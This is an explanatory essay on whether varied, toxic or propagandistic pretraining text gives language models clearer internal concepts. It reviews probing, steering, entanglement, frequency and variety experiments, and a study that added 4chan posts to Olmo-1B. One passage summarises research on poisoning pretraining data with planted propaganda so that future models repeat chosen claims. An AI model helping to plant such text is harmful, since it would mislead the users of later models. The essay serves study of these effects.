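# Whether varied or propagandistic training text gives language models richer internal representations, and how to test it

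## What would it mean for a language model's representations to become richer?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text, and it learns almost everything it can do from the text its developers train it on. Most of that text comes from the public web, which mixes news and encyclopaedias with insults, hoaxes, advertising and government messaging. Developers commonly filter out the worst of it because they expect a model trained on abuse to produce abuse. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that removing toxic text also removes variety and keeps a model from building a complete representation of the world. They trained small models with and without posts from the forum 4chan, and reported a clearer internal concept of toxicity in the models trained on the posts. The same might hold for falsehoods or propaganda. Testing that requires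 first defining "clearer" or "richer" for a model's internal representations, which consist of numbers.

### How a model represents a text

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the training software then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the actual next token slightly more probable. For example, if a government press release begins "Thanks to the ministry's far-sighted leadership, the grain harvest has once again", a model trained on thousands of such releases will put much of its probability on words like "exceeded". The sentence isn't labelled as official, flattering or true, so if the model learns to encode any of those properties, it does so because they help predict the next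 word. Developers can also resume this process on a finished model with documents they choose, which researchers call continued pretraining.

While the model processes the release, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, the Meta model that Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, searched for signs of party politics, has 32 layers with 4,096 activations per token in each. Its state at the word "harvest" in any one layer is therefore a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

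A feature is a property of the text that these activations encode: that the release is official, say, or that it praises someone. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, ask for more before they use the word: the encoding must also affect what the model does. Many features appear to take the form of directions in the space. On this view, known as linear representation, the activations h are roughly a sum,

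h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

in which each φ is the direction of one feature and each α its strength in the text at hand. The press release might have a large α for "official", another for "praise", a smaller one for "farming" and almost nothing for "recipe". A weighted sum of the activations, φ·h, then estimates how strongly a feature is present. Barez and colleagues treat linear representation as a useful approximation, since some features spread over several directions or follow curved shapes.

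Text has far more than 4,096 properties. Models seem to handle this through superposition, which means packing more features into a space than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of five directions in a two-dimensional space. However they are arranged, at least two will overlap by 0.81 or more, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (along the same line). Spaces with thousands of dimensions have much more room, and few features are present in any one passage, so the interference can stay small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, predicts that common or important features tend to receive cleaner directions, while packing rare ones together does less harm. If press releases are scarce in the training text, "official praise" may share much of its direction with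 advertising or sports commentary.

### Reading a feature and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to test whether a feature can be read from them. For the running example, they would put press releases and independent news reports through the model, record the activations, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. Tam did this with 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. At layer 18, the probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUC of 0.945, which means that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model to name the author's party, it was right for 64.4% of the tweets. This suggests that a model can encode a property that its answers reflect poorly, but the gap between the two figures doesn't measure hidden knowledge,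 because they are different metrics and the probe was trained on labelled examples.

A probe shows that information is present, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers steer the model by adding a feature's direction to the activations, or removing it, while the model runs, and they watch how the output changes. When Tam pushed Llama one way along the partisan direction, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with a promise of insurance for every American, and when pushed the other way, it wrote "be a nightmare for taxpayers". The direction evidently influences what the model writes. But the same pushes also produced invented quotations from real politicians, and on several prompts the output still leaned politically after Tam removed the direction. Successful steering therefore does not prove that a direction captures all of a concept, or only that concept.

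### Four meanings of "richer"

Suppose developers add thousands of press releases to a model's training text, and someone reports that the model now represents official messaging better. This claim could mean four things.

The feature may have become easier to read out, so that an equally simple probe now makes fewer mistakes in telling press releases from other news. This gain is the easiest to measure and probably the least informative, because later layers may never use the information and the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the property. Even a probe that works on new data may not have found a single shared concept. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to tell rhetorical questions, a common device of persuasion, from sincere ones in two collections of social-media posts. Probes trained on one collection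 worked on the other with an AUC of about 0.7 to 0.8, but when probes from the two collections ranked the same posts, the overlap among their top-ranked posts was often below 0.2. Some probes had captured the stance of an extended argument, while others had captured the form of a single question.

A different gain is that the feature overlaps less with others. Li, Chen and colleagues measure this as entanglement, the largest overlap between a feature's direction and any other:

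Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i,

where every direction v has length 1. Entanglement matters mainly for steering. If the directions for "official" and "formal prose" overlap by 0.6, a push of 10 units along one moves the activations 6 units along the other, and an attempt to make the model sound less official also makes it chattier. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) cites reports of such side effects in practice. A probe may still read both features accurately, since its weights can cancel out the overlap, so a feature can be perfectly readable and badly entangled at once.

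Less overlap between features is not always an improvement. Three directions in a plane can each have an overlap of 0.5 with the others, but if one moves further from the other two, those two end up closer together. Making a model's propaganda feature more distinct might therefore make other features less distinct. Some overlap is also accurate. Official statements usually praise the government, so a model that represented being an official statement and praising the government as wholly separate properties would miss a real connection.

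"Richer" can also mean that the activations use more dimensions. Researchers measure this by effective rank, roughly the number of directions along which the activations vary, but a higher rank isn't necessarily better. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied two families of open models. Effective rank grew two- to threefold during one phase of pretraining, and towards the end of that phase the models' predictions matched the short word sequences of their training text most closely. Afterwards the activations contracted onto fewer directions while accuracy on factual questions kept rising. Adding press releases to the training text could therefore raise effective rank just because the model had more phrases to store.

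Under the most demanding definition, the feature must apply to new cases and affect behaviour. A model with a concept of official messaging should detect it in a press release from a government absent from its training text, or in one written without the usual flourishes, and its answers should change when researchers alter the feature. Only a model that meets both conditions has grown conceptually, and better behaviour alone would not show that it has. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) disputes the common assumption that a network whose performance improves must also have better internal representations. The network may instead use several separate mechanisms, each tangled up with unrelated functions, to do what one reusable concept could do. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) draws the same distinction and argues that present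 learning methods mostly produce the tangled kind.

### Rival explanations of an apparent gain

A measured improvement may reflect more training text on the subject rather than conceptual growth. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs such as "France" and "Paris" appeared together in training text, and compared the counts with how well a simple linear rule reproduced the model's step from country to capital. The two correlated strongly (r = 0.82). Good linear representations consistently appeared once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), and about 4,000 times in a smaller one. The study covers factual relations and does not manipulate the data, so it applies to propaganda only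 by analogy. But adding ten thousand press releases to the training text would also add mentions of ministries and harvests, and neutral reports on the same subjects might improve the representations as much.

The remedy is to compare models trained on the same amount of text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives a small example, using a compact training corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences slightly lowered the models' performance, but removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered it just as much, so the loss came from having less text. Removing the toxic sentences did, however, reduce the models' social biases much more than removing harmless ones.

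Memorisation is another candidate. A model that reproduces passages from the ministry's releases may have stored them without learning any rule that applies to new ones. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) tracks how memorisation and generalisation diverge in tiny models trained on an artificial language. Early in training, the models assigned rising probability to both training strings and valid new strings. Later, the largest of the three models assigned ever more probability to the training strings and much less to the new ones, so a test that used only training strings would have shown steady improvement.

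Surface fluency is harder to rule out, because it carries over to new text. A model with surface fluency has picked up phrases such as "far-sighted leadership" and "once again", and writes convincing releases without representing what makes them persuasion. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem in propaganda classifiers trained on articles that were given their outlet's label. One such classifier did well only on outlets it had already seen, apparently because it had learned to recognise the outlet. A probe trained on one ministry's releases could likewise succeed by recognising the ministry.

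Training text may also change only a model's opinions. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that continued pretraining on news scripted by the Chinese government made a model's answers more favourable to that government. This shift is a real effect of the text, but a model that praises the government more is not necessarily better at recognising when someone else is praising it, and may have become worse at it.

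### Kinds of text

"Bad data" covers texts with different faults. Toxic text is hostile in tone, with insults, slurs or threats. False text makes untrue claims, which may follow one consistent rule or story that a model can learn, or may be scattered errors from which it can learn little beyond the errors themselves. Junk, such as spam and garbled web pages, has hardly any content that could be right or wrong. Varied text need not be bad, as when a ministry's press release, a table of statistics and a farmer's letter of complaint all describe the same harvest.

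Unlike all of these, propaganda is defined by its purpose. Da San Martino and colleagues quote a 1938 definition of propaganda as expression deliberately designed to influence people's opinions or actions towards predetermined ends. Its claims may be true or false, whereas disinformation is false and aims to harm. The harvest release could be accurate in every figure and still be propaganda because of its loaded wording and what it leaves out, so an experiment on false statements cannot simply replace one on propaganda. Purpose is also hard to measure. Waight and colleagues study "state-coordinated media", news text that a government scripted or selected, partly because its origin is traceable and partly because "propaganda" is often a term of abuse.

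Some people plant text to affect the language models that will be trained on it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) distinguish between planting text to make a future model repeat particular claims to its users and planting it to damage the model itself. Waight and colleagues note that state media can work much like planted text even when nobody had a language model in mind.

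Pretraining on varied or propagandistic text differs from "adversarial training" as the term is used in image recognition. There, engineers make tiny changes to pictures, chosen to fool a classifier, and then train the classifier on the altered pictures with the correct labels, which teach it to classify them correctly. Pretraining on a ministry's press release provides no such correction, because the target at every step is the next piece of the release's text, whether or not it is true.

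### A weak and a strong hypothesis

The weak form of the hypothesis is that exposure to a kind of text helps a model recognise it. This is intuitively plausible, because a model trained on a lot of official messaging can predict the next word better if it detects early on that a ministry is speaking. Without such text, training gives the model little reason to develop a separate direction for official messaging. But a filtered corpus still contains histories of propaganda, quotations from it and criticism of it, which may teach recognition more directly because they identify it as propaganda. Supposedly clean text may also contain plenty of propaganda itself. Waight and colleagues, for example, found Chinese state-coordinated media in a widely used open training corpus. If so, the choice is between less exposure and more, and the benefit of more may be slight.

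The strong form of the claim is that exposure improves the model's wider understanding, whether of politics, of persuasion or of the events described. Li, Chen and colleagues lean toward this view when they write of a complete representation of the world, and they cite earlier work in which filtering out toxic text also hurt performance on most kinds of question answering. For propaganda, the argument would be that predicting a ministry's press release well takes some grasp of what the ministry wants, whom it is addressing and which facts embarrass it, and that understanding motives is useful for much more than press releases.

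The objection is that a model may need far less than this to predict the text. The ministry's usual phrasing is enough to continue most of its sentences, without any representation of the true size of the harvest. Whatever the model does store has to share space with its other features. A model also can't learn what a release leaves out from that release alone. It needs other accounts of the same harvest, and then at least part of any gain is due to the variety of the text rather than the propaganda in it.

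## Does seeing the same thing in more varied text change what a model learns?

Press releases might help a model simply by making its training text more varied. Suppose the text states 1,000 times that the grain harvest exceeded the plan. It could repeat one sentence 1,000 times or use 1,000 sentences that each word the fact differently. The fact's frequency (how often it appears) is the same in both cases, but its variety (how many different contexts it appears in) is 1 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. In ordinary text the two usually rise together, because a fact that many people mention also appears in many wordings. To find out which one matters, researchers write artificial text in which they control both.

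### Varying the contexts but not the count

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) built their text from facts and templates. Each of the 100 facts is a pair of arbitrary tokens, a source and a target, that always go together, as "France" goes with "Paris". A template supplies the context. It has a table of the probabilities with which each of three meaningless tokens follows another, used to generate filler, and two reserved positions in a sequence of 50 tokens, one in each half. To make a training sequence, the researchers generated filler from one of 10 templates, then put a fact's source in the earlier reserved position and its target in the later one.

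The diversity level is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training, and it ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. At 0.2, each fact appears in two randomly chosen templates, and the researchers test it in the other eight. The model has seen those eight templates with other facts, so only the combination of fact and template is new. In the test, the model receives the first half of a sequence, including the source, and writes the second half. It passes if the correct target is the only fact token it writes.

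Each fact appears about 19,000 times at every diversity level, over 30,000 training steps of 64 sequences each. At a diversity level of 0.2, a fact appears roughly 9,600 times in each of two templates, and at 0.9, about 2,100 times in each of nine. If the resulting models differ, the cause is how the appearances were spread across templates.

Behnia and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) with four layers and 32 activations per token in each layer. All the models eventually recalled every fact in the templates where they had seen it, but those trained on more varied text took longer. In new templates, the models trained at 0.2 or below made severe errors, and in most set-ups longer training didn't fix them, even though recall in familiar templates stayed almost perfect. After 3,000 steps, the models trained on text of intermediate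 variety had the best recall in new templates. The models trained on the most varied text were still failing in familiar templates too at that point, but they just needed more training and had caught up by 16,000 steps.

The harm from low variety depended on how the templates differed. If they all reserved the same two positions and differed only in their filler, low variety merely delayed recall in new templates, because the fixed position reliably marked where the target belonged. If the positions differed, low variety was much more harmful. In the set-ups where each template had its own filler rule, prolonged training below a diversity level of about 0.3 also made the filler in new combinations drift away from that rule. Models with ten layers learned faster than models with one, but they too failed to recall facts in new templates at the lowest diversity levels.

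### Where the failure arises

The small models had enough capacity to solve the task, since the same architecture succeeded with more varied text. Behnia and colleagues therefore looked for which parts of the model had trained poorly. They took a model trained at a diversity level of 0.1, froze everything except the output layer, which turns the final activations into next-token probabilities, and retrained that layer on text at 0.9. Recall in new templates barely improved, so the activations must have lacked something the output layer needed.

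In the reverse experiment, the researchers took a model trained on text at 0.9, froze everything except the output layer, and trained a new output layer only on text at 0.1. It reached perfect recall. But when they unfroze the rest of the model and continued training it on the 0.1 text, recall got worse. If larger models behave the same way, continued pretraining on a monotonous collection of documents could degrade representations learned from the original, more varied text.

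To narrow down the fault, they trained new models at 0.1 with selected components copied from the successful model and frozen. The token embeddings are the lists of numbers with which a model first represents each token, and attention is the mechanism that moves information between positions. Copying either one fixed the placement of facts and most of the filler, but it didn't restore recall. The following scores are for new templates after 10,000 steps, when the templates differed in both filler and positions:

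| Copied from the successful model | Correct target recalled |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% |
| Token embeddings | 5% |
| Output layer | 60% |
| Token embeddings and output layer | 89% |
| Token embeddings, attention and output layer | 96% |

The output layer alone gave the model an early advantage but made no difference to recall by the end of training. Recall in new contexts required both good activations and a matching output layer. The output layer was also the reason variety slowed learning. When the researchers copied and froze it, models learned facts at about the same pace at every diversity level from 0.5 to 0.9.

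In the set-up where only the positions varied, they also tested whether activations at the source token grouped by fact or by template. The activations grouped mainly by fact at every diversity level. Greater variety weakened the grouping by template but left the grouping by fact about as strong. Variety therefore seems to have removed traces of the context from an existing representation of the fact. This is closer to reduced entanglement than to a new feature, although they measured grouping rather than overlap between directions.

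The main limitation is that the filler carries no information about the facts. A model succeeds here by learning to ignore context, whereas in real text the context of a claim often explains it or gives a reason to doubt it.

### Frequency as the first rival explanation

Frequency has large effects of its own. The main evidence from full-sized language models comes from Merullo and colleagues, who found a link between co-occurrence and the quality of linear representations. They judged quality by whether editing the model's activations changed its answer as intended, such as making it say that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. They called a relation nearly perfectly linear if it scored above 0.9 on such edits, where 1 means that every edit works.

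Relations consistently met this standard above about 1,000 co-occurrences in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J (six billion parameters) and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. Co-occurrence frequency correlated more strongly with representation quality (r = 0.82) than the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59). The stage of training mattered little, since relations that had already passed the threshold in early versions of OLMo usually had good linear representations.

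Models sometimes answered correctly even below the threshold. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average, and only 44% of the edits worked, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time after seeing five examples. A model can evidently get answers right without the linear representation researchers look for.

Because of these thresholds, frequency is the first explanation to rule out when someone reports a benefit from unusual text. Suppose a filtered corpus mentions a ministry together with its slogan 600 times, and developers add press releases with 600 more such mentions. If the threshold for this pair is 1,000, a clean linear representation may appear, and propaganda will seem to have enriched the model, although 600 neutral mentions might have done the same. This objection is especially strong for text that developers usually filter out, because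 its names and phrases are rare elsewhere, whereas another 600 mentions of France and Paris would change very little. It applies equally to toxic posts, which add more examples of toxicity as well as any variety.

However, Merullo and colleagues counted co-occurrences, not distinct contexts. A pair that appears 1,000 times in web text has probably appeared in hundreds of different sentences, so their frequency thresholds may partly be variety thresholds. If an experiment matches only the number of mentions or only the number of contexts, the other could still have caused the gain.

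### Biographies and regression problems

Before the work on templates, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) studied this distinction in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained a model on the biographies, taught it to answer questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half. With one biography per person, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. With five per person, which differed in wording and sentence order, it answered 96.6%. A larger model trained 1,350 times on a single biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly but still failed the questions.

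The order of the sentences mattered at least as much as their wording. Training on five differently worded biographies in a fixed order raised accuracy to 41%, while training on five reorderings of identical sentences raised it to 70%. Probes of the model's activations suggest a reason for these gains. After training on a single biography per person, a probe could hardly predict the person's employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding details, roughly as "born on 2 October, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". After training on reworded and reordered biographies, a probe could predict the employer almost as soon as the model had processed the person's name. This change in the internal representation is useful because a question about someone's employer usually contains the name and none of the other details.

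In the same year, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied whether variety helps a model learn a method. Their transformer had to infer a rule from examples in its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Each task had a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**, and each example gave an input **x** and an output

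y = **w** · **x** + noise.

After seeing up to 16 examples, the model had to predict the output for another input. It could store the lists **w** from training and choose among them by how well they fit the examples, which works only for tasks seen in training. Or it could learn ridge regression, a general method that estimates **w** from the examples and also works for new tasks.

The effect of more examples depended on how many different tasks were in the training data. Up to about 16,000 tasks, more examples of the same tasks pushed the model towards the stored lists and made it worse on new tasks. From about 33,000 tasks, more examples pushed it towards the general method instead. A smaller transformer switched between about 2,000 and 4,000 tasks, perhaps because it had less room to store them. These thresholds can't be applied to press releases, because language doesn't divide neatly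 into tasks as regression problems do.

### Tests on larger models

Several studies from 2026 test whether the benefit also appears in ordinary language models. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining OLMo-2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 36 documents (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports) that were too recent to be in the original training data. In one condition, the models were trained repeatedly on the original documents, and in another, on the originals and nine paraphrases of each. In two more conditions, some or all of the text was "auxiliary views", which another model produced by rewriting the same content as a blog post, a textbook chapter, and questions and answers. The amount of text about the documents was the same in every condition.

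In the version closest to real pretraining, the researchers resumed the training of the seven-billion-parameter model where its developers had reached step 925,000, with the original settings, and mixed in the documents for 100 steps. They then gave it multiple-choice questions about facts stated in the documents and about conclusions that follow from those facts:

| Text added to training | Stated facts | Inferences |
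|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference, but presenting the content in another form and for another purpose helped considerably, especially with inferences. The advantage was slight in the one-billion-parameter model, became apparent at seven billion, and grew with model size. It also held for nearly all measurements on five other models. A trial in which people wrote the additional versions also found an advantage, but it covered only two documents.

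Lee and colleagues also explain why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrases. The benefit depends on batch size, the number of sequences a model processes before its parameters are updated. In small batches, a model trained repeatedly on the same original texts improved for about 20 exposures and then deteriorated, while one trained on paraphrases kept improving for about 40. In large batches, the other text in each batch protected against deterioration in much the same way, so paraphrases added little. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 sequences and found a large benefit, whereas an earlier study with batches of 2,048 found that paraphrases made learning worse.

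Auxiliary views may add explanation as well as variety, and the gains could come from the explanation. A textbook chapter, for example, explains things that a court opinion leaves unexplained. Lee and colleagues found that the rewritten texts contained the answer phrases less often than the originals did, and that the results hardly depended on which of eleven model configurations did the rewriting. These checks make it unlikely that a stronger model was just passing on its knowledge, but they don't separate the effect of variety from that of explanation. The researchers didn't look for a new feature, but they measured how far training moved the model's parameters. Paraphrases moved them furthest, and adding auxiliary views reduced the movement. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a more general encoding, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

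Varied wording has a clearer effect when developers teach a model one fact at a time. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. One version of the training repeated each fact in two fixed formats, and the other used 24 varied examples. The researchers then asked the models questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen. They graded each answer both leniently, accepting any that stated the fact, and strictly, requiring the right conclusion.

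Models trained on repeated statements of a fact scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient scoring than under strict scoring, which means they could often state the fact without being able to use it. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. More repetition did not consistently improve scores on the questions that required using the fact. Some of the varied examples spelled out consequences of the fact, which might have made the test easier. But varied prompts for stating the fact, without any consequences, still cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4. The batch size was one, where Lee and colleagues' results suggest varied wording should help most.

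*Octen-WebGR* (2026) reports a similar split in a practical task where a model must name the right web page for a search query. After 16 exposures to each pair of query and page, a model with 0.6 billion parameters ranked the right page first for 67.4% of its training pairs, beating a model with 14 billion parameters that had seen each pair twice (64.3%). Repeating the same queries didn't improve results on queries outside the training data, but spreading the exposures over different queries for each page did. According to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), rephrasing factual text instead of repeating it also improved the results of *Kimi K2* (2025), a model with one trillion parameters, on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions.

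### One message in many wordings

Propaganda often repeats one message in many wordings, so it varies in wording but little in other ways. If every newspaper prints a ministry's press release about the harvest word for word, a model may learn to recite it and do little else with it. If each newspaper rewrites the release, the experiments on biographies and invented facts suggest that the model will more readily use the claim elsewhere, such as when someone asks whether the country needs to import grain. The message would then have more influence on the model's answers, whether or not the model had become better at recognising it as propaganda.

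The form of the rewriting probably matters too. Changing a few adjectives is like paraphrasing, which did little in large batches. A campaign that also presents the record harvest as a school lesson, a farmer's interview and a column of readers' questions is more like the auxiliary views, so by analogy it should teach the claim better. Researchers could imitate such a campaign fairly easily. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used a model to turn each of its invented facts into 200 to 300 short documents per language, including blog posts, news items, advertisements and forum replies.

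To learn what official messaging is, a model needs examples that vary in subject and outlet, not just wording. In the template experiments, a fact became usable in new contexts when it had appeared in enough different ones. Here, official messaging takes the place of the fact, and the subjects and outlets are the contexts. Ten thousand wordings of the harvest message all share one subject, so a model could easily tie "official" to "harvest". Releases about roads, schools and wars from several governments would make that shortcut less useful, and adding independent reports on the same subjects would make it even less useful. The analogy to the template experiments is loose, because a purpose that runs through a whole text is harder to isolate than a pair of tokens.

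Propaganda also tends to leave out exceptions, and a model may need them. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) studied how models learn generalisations such as "airplanes are fast", which should hold for red airplanes but not for airplanes with broken engines. They trained a 68-million-parameter model on children's stories with added generalisations about two invented groups, such as "valins are poor". Some versions of the text only repeated the generalisation. Others gave individual examples, exceptions, or circumstances that made it more or less likely to hold, and one version mixed all of these.

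The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked contexts correctly, for instance by making "fast" more likely after a mention of strong engines. The mixture scored highest, but only slightly, at 51% against 47% for pure repetition. No version of the text taught the model to distinguish reliably between a context that weakens a generalisation and one that contradicts it. Repetition stood out because it produced a model that hardly adjusted the generalisation to context. The generalisation survived irrelevant details in 90% of comparisons, but a context that should have strengthened it did so in only 3%.

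Mun and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between such patterns in the training text and the performance of existing models with up to 32 billion parameters. One of the generalisations those models handled worst was that blueberries are rich in antioxidants. Of the sampled passages that mentioned both blueberries and antioxidants, 67% simply stated the claim, compared with a median of 0.7% across all the generalisations tested.

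A harvest campaign that never mentions a bad year resembles pure repetition in this respect, even if its wording varies often. A corpus of only rebuttals might be no better. Training on exceptions alone gave the lowest score, about 41%, and the model largely failed to learn the generalisation they were exceptions to.

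## Did training on 4chan posts give models a clearer concept of toxicity?

Unlike the experiments on variety, the study by Li and colleagues used text that most developers filter out, so it is the most direct evidence on whether unwanted text can improve a model's concepts. Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. They usually train or adjust it first to be helpful and inoffensive, a stage called post-training. Earlier research had found that post-training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it, so the mechanism is easy to reactivate. Li and colleagues therefore proposed letting the model learn about toxicity thoroughly during pretraining, in the hope that a clear concept of it would make toxic output easier to suppress later.

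### Twelve features in four dimensions

Li and colleagues first tried the idea on a toy transformer whose features they could count. Its training text came from three Markov chains, which choose each symbol at random with probabilities that depend on the previous symbol. All three chains used the same four symbols. Each chain contributed four distinct sequences, and the researchers treated each sequence as one feature, for a total of 12. The transformer had only four activations per token, so the features had to share directions.

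They estimated each feature's direction with probes and calculated its entanglement Eᵢ, or largest overlap with any other feature. They ignored the sign of the overlap, because two opposite directions are as entangled as two identical ones: any push towards one feature is a push away from the other. When N features share M dimensions and N is larger than M, a result called the Welch bound sets a floor for the most entangled feature:

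max Eᵢ ≥ √[(N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)]

For 12 features in four dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43.

Li and colleagues then made one chain rare and varied how much text it contributed compared with the other two. They trained ten models with different seeds on each mixture. When the rare chain contributed little text, its features were more entangled than the rest. As it contributed more, their entanglement dropped sharply toward the average for the other features, about 0.8, but not below it. Entanglement stayed far above the theoretical minimum for all features.

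Frequency alone could produce this effect, since the sequences had no meaning, hostile or friendly. A model that had seen few recipes should benefit from more recipes in the same way. Applying the result to toxicity assumes that toxic text is rare in a filtered corpus, which is plausible. It also assumes that a model's toxicity feature behaves like a fixed sequence of symbols, which is less certain, because toxicity is a judgement that applies to many texts with little wording in common.

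### Adding 4chan posts to Olmo-1B

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters. The clean text came from C4, a widely used collection of filtered web pages, and the toxic text from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They kept the amount of C4 constant, added 4chan posts until these made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the mixture, and trained two models with different seeds on each mixture. They deliberately made the highest share excessive so that the range would include the best value.

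The models' general abilities hardly changed. Their average score on eight standard benchmarks stayed at 51% or 52% for every mixture. Li and colleagues also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, to compare models trained on equal amounts of text. The score rose from 31.2% without 4chan posts to 32.8% when they made up 20% of the mixture, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Recognition of toxicity improved more steadily. The more 4chan posts a model had seen, the better it identified toxic statements in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written, often implicitly hateful statements about 13 demographic groups.

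To test whether the internal concept had improved too, Li and colleagues compared the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 25% 4chan posts. Each model has 24 layers with 16 attention heads per layer, the units that carry out attention, or 384 in total. They recorded every head's activations at the last token of each of 8,960 ToxiGen texts, then trained a probe for each head on four-fifths of the texts and tested it on the rest.

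The probes were slightly more accurate on average in the 4chan model, by about one percentage point (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18, p = 0.0002). Li and colleagues give more weight to the finding that the 4chan model had more heads with unusually high probe accuracy. Steering typically acts only on such heads.

They also trained new probes on a different set of toxic comments, took the toxicity direction from the most accurate layer, and listed the 50 tokens whose vectors in the output layer were nearest to it. By their count, about 6 of the 50 were toxic in the clean model and about 11 in the 4chan model. Both lists are noisy. The clean model's list has "hate" and "fool" next to "WorldCat" and "politico", and the 4chan model's has "stupid" and "mock" next to "nearby" and "complex". The 4chan model's list also includes "Jew" and "Jews", which are not insults in themselves. If the count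 of 11 includes them, part of the increase may reflect whom the posters were attacking rather than a clearer concept of toxicity.

### Steering the models away from toxicity

The steering results are more impressive. Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, which steers a model by acting on selected attention heads, in this case 30 heads at three strengths. They compared it with a prompt that asked the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content. The models continued 3,000 texts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished texts chosen because they tend to draw toxic completions. An automatic classifier called Perspective rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100.

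Heavy steering can ruin a model's language, and a model that writes nonsense isn't toxic. Li and colleagues therefore also measured each model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts ordinary web text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts:

| Model and treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
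| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean, prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

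Without treatment, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the clean model, but with treatment it is less toxic. Medium and strong steering damage the 4chan model's language more, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar loss than at equal steering strength. The clean model under medium steering scores 28.31 on ToxiGen at a loss of 2.72. The 4chan model under weak steering scores 16.25 at a loss of 2.65, so it is both less toxic and less damaged.

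On RealToxicityPrompts the advantage is much smaller. The same two rows have almost equal toxicity (20.41 and 20.09), so the 4chan model's only advantage is its lower loss. With heavier steering, even that mostly disappears. The clean model reaches a toxicity of 13.33 at a loss of 2.88, and the 4chan model reaches 14.28 at 2.85. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues trained the attention-head probes on ToxiGen. If they used those probes to choose the heads and directions for steering, as their description suggests, the intervention would suit ToxiGen best.

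Steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan posts in their training data rose, and were least toxic at about 10%. Above that share they became more toxic again, but they were still less toxic than the steered model trained without 4chan posts. Untreated models became more toxic with each increase up to 20%.

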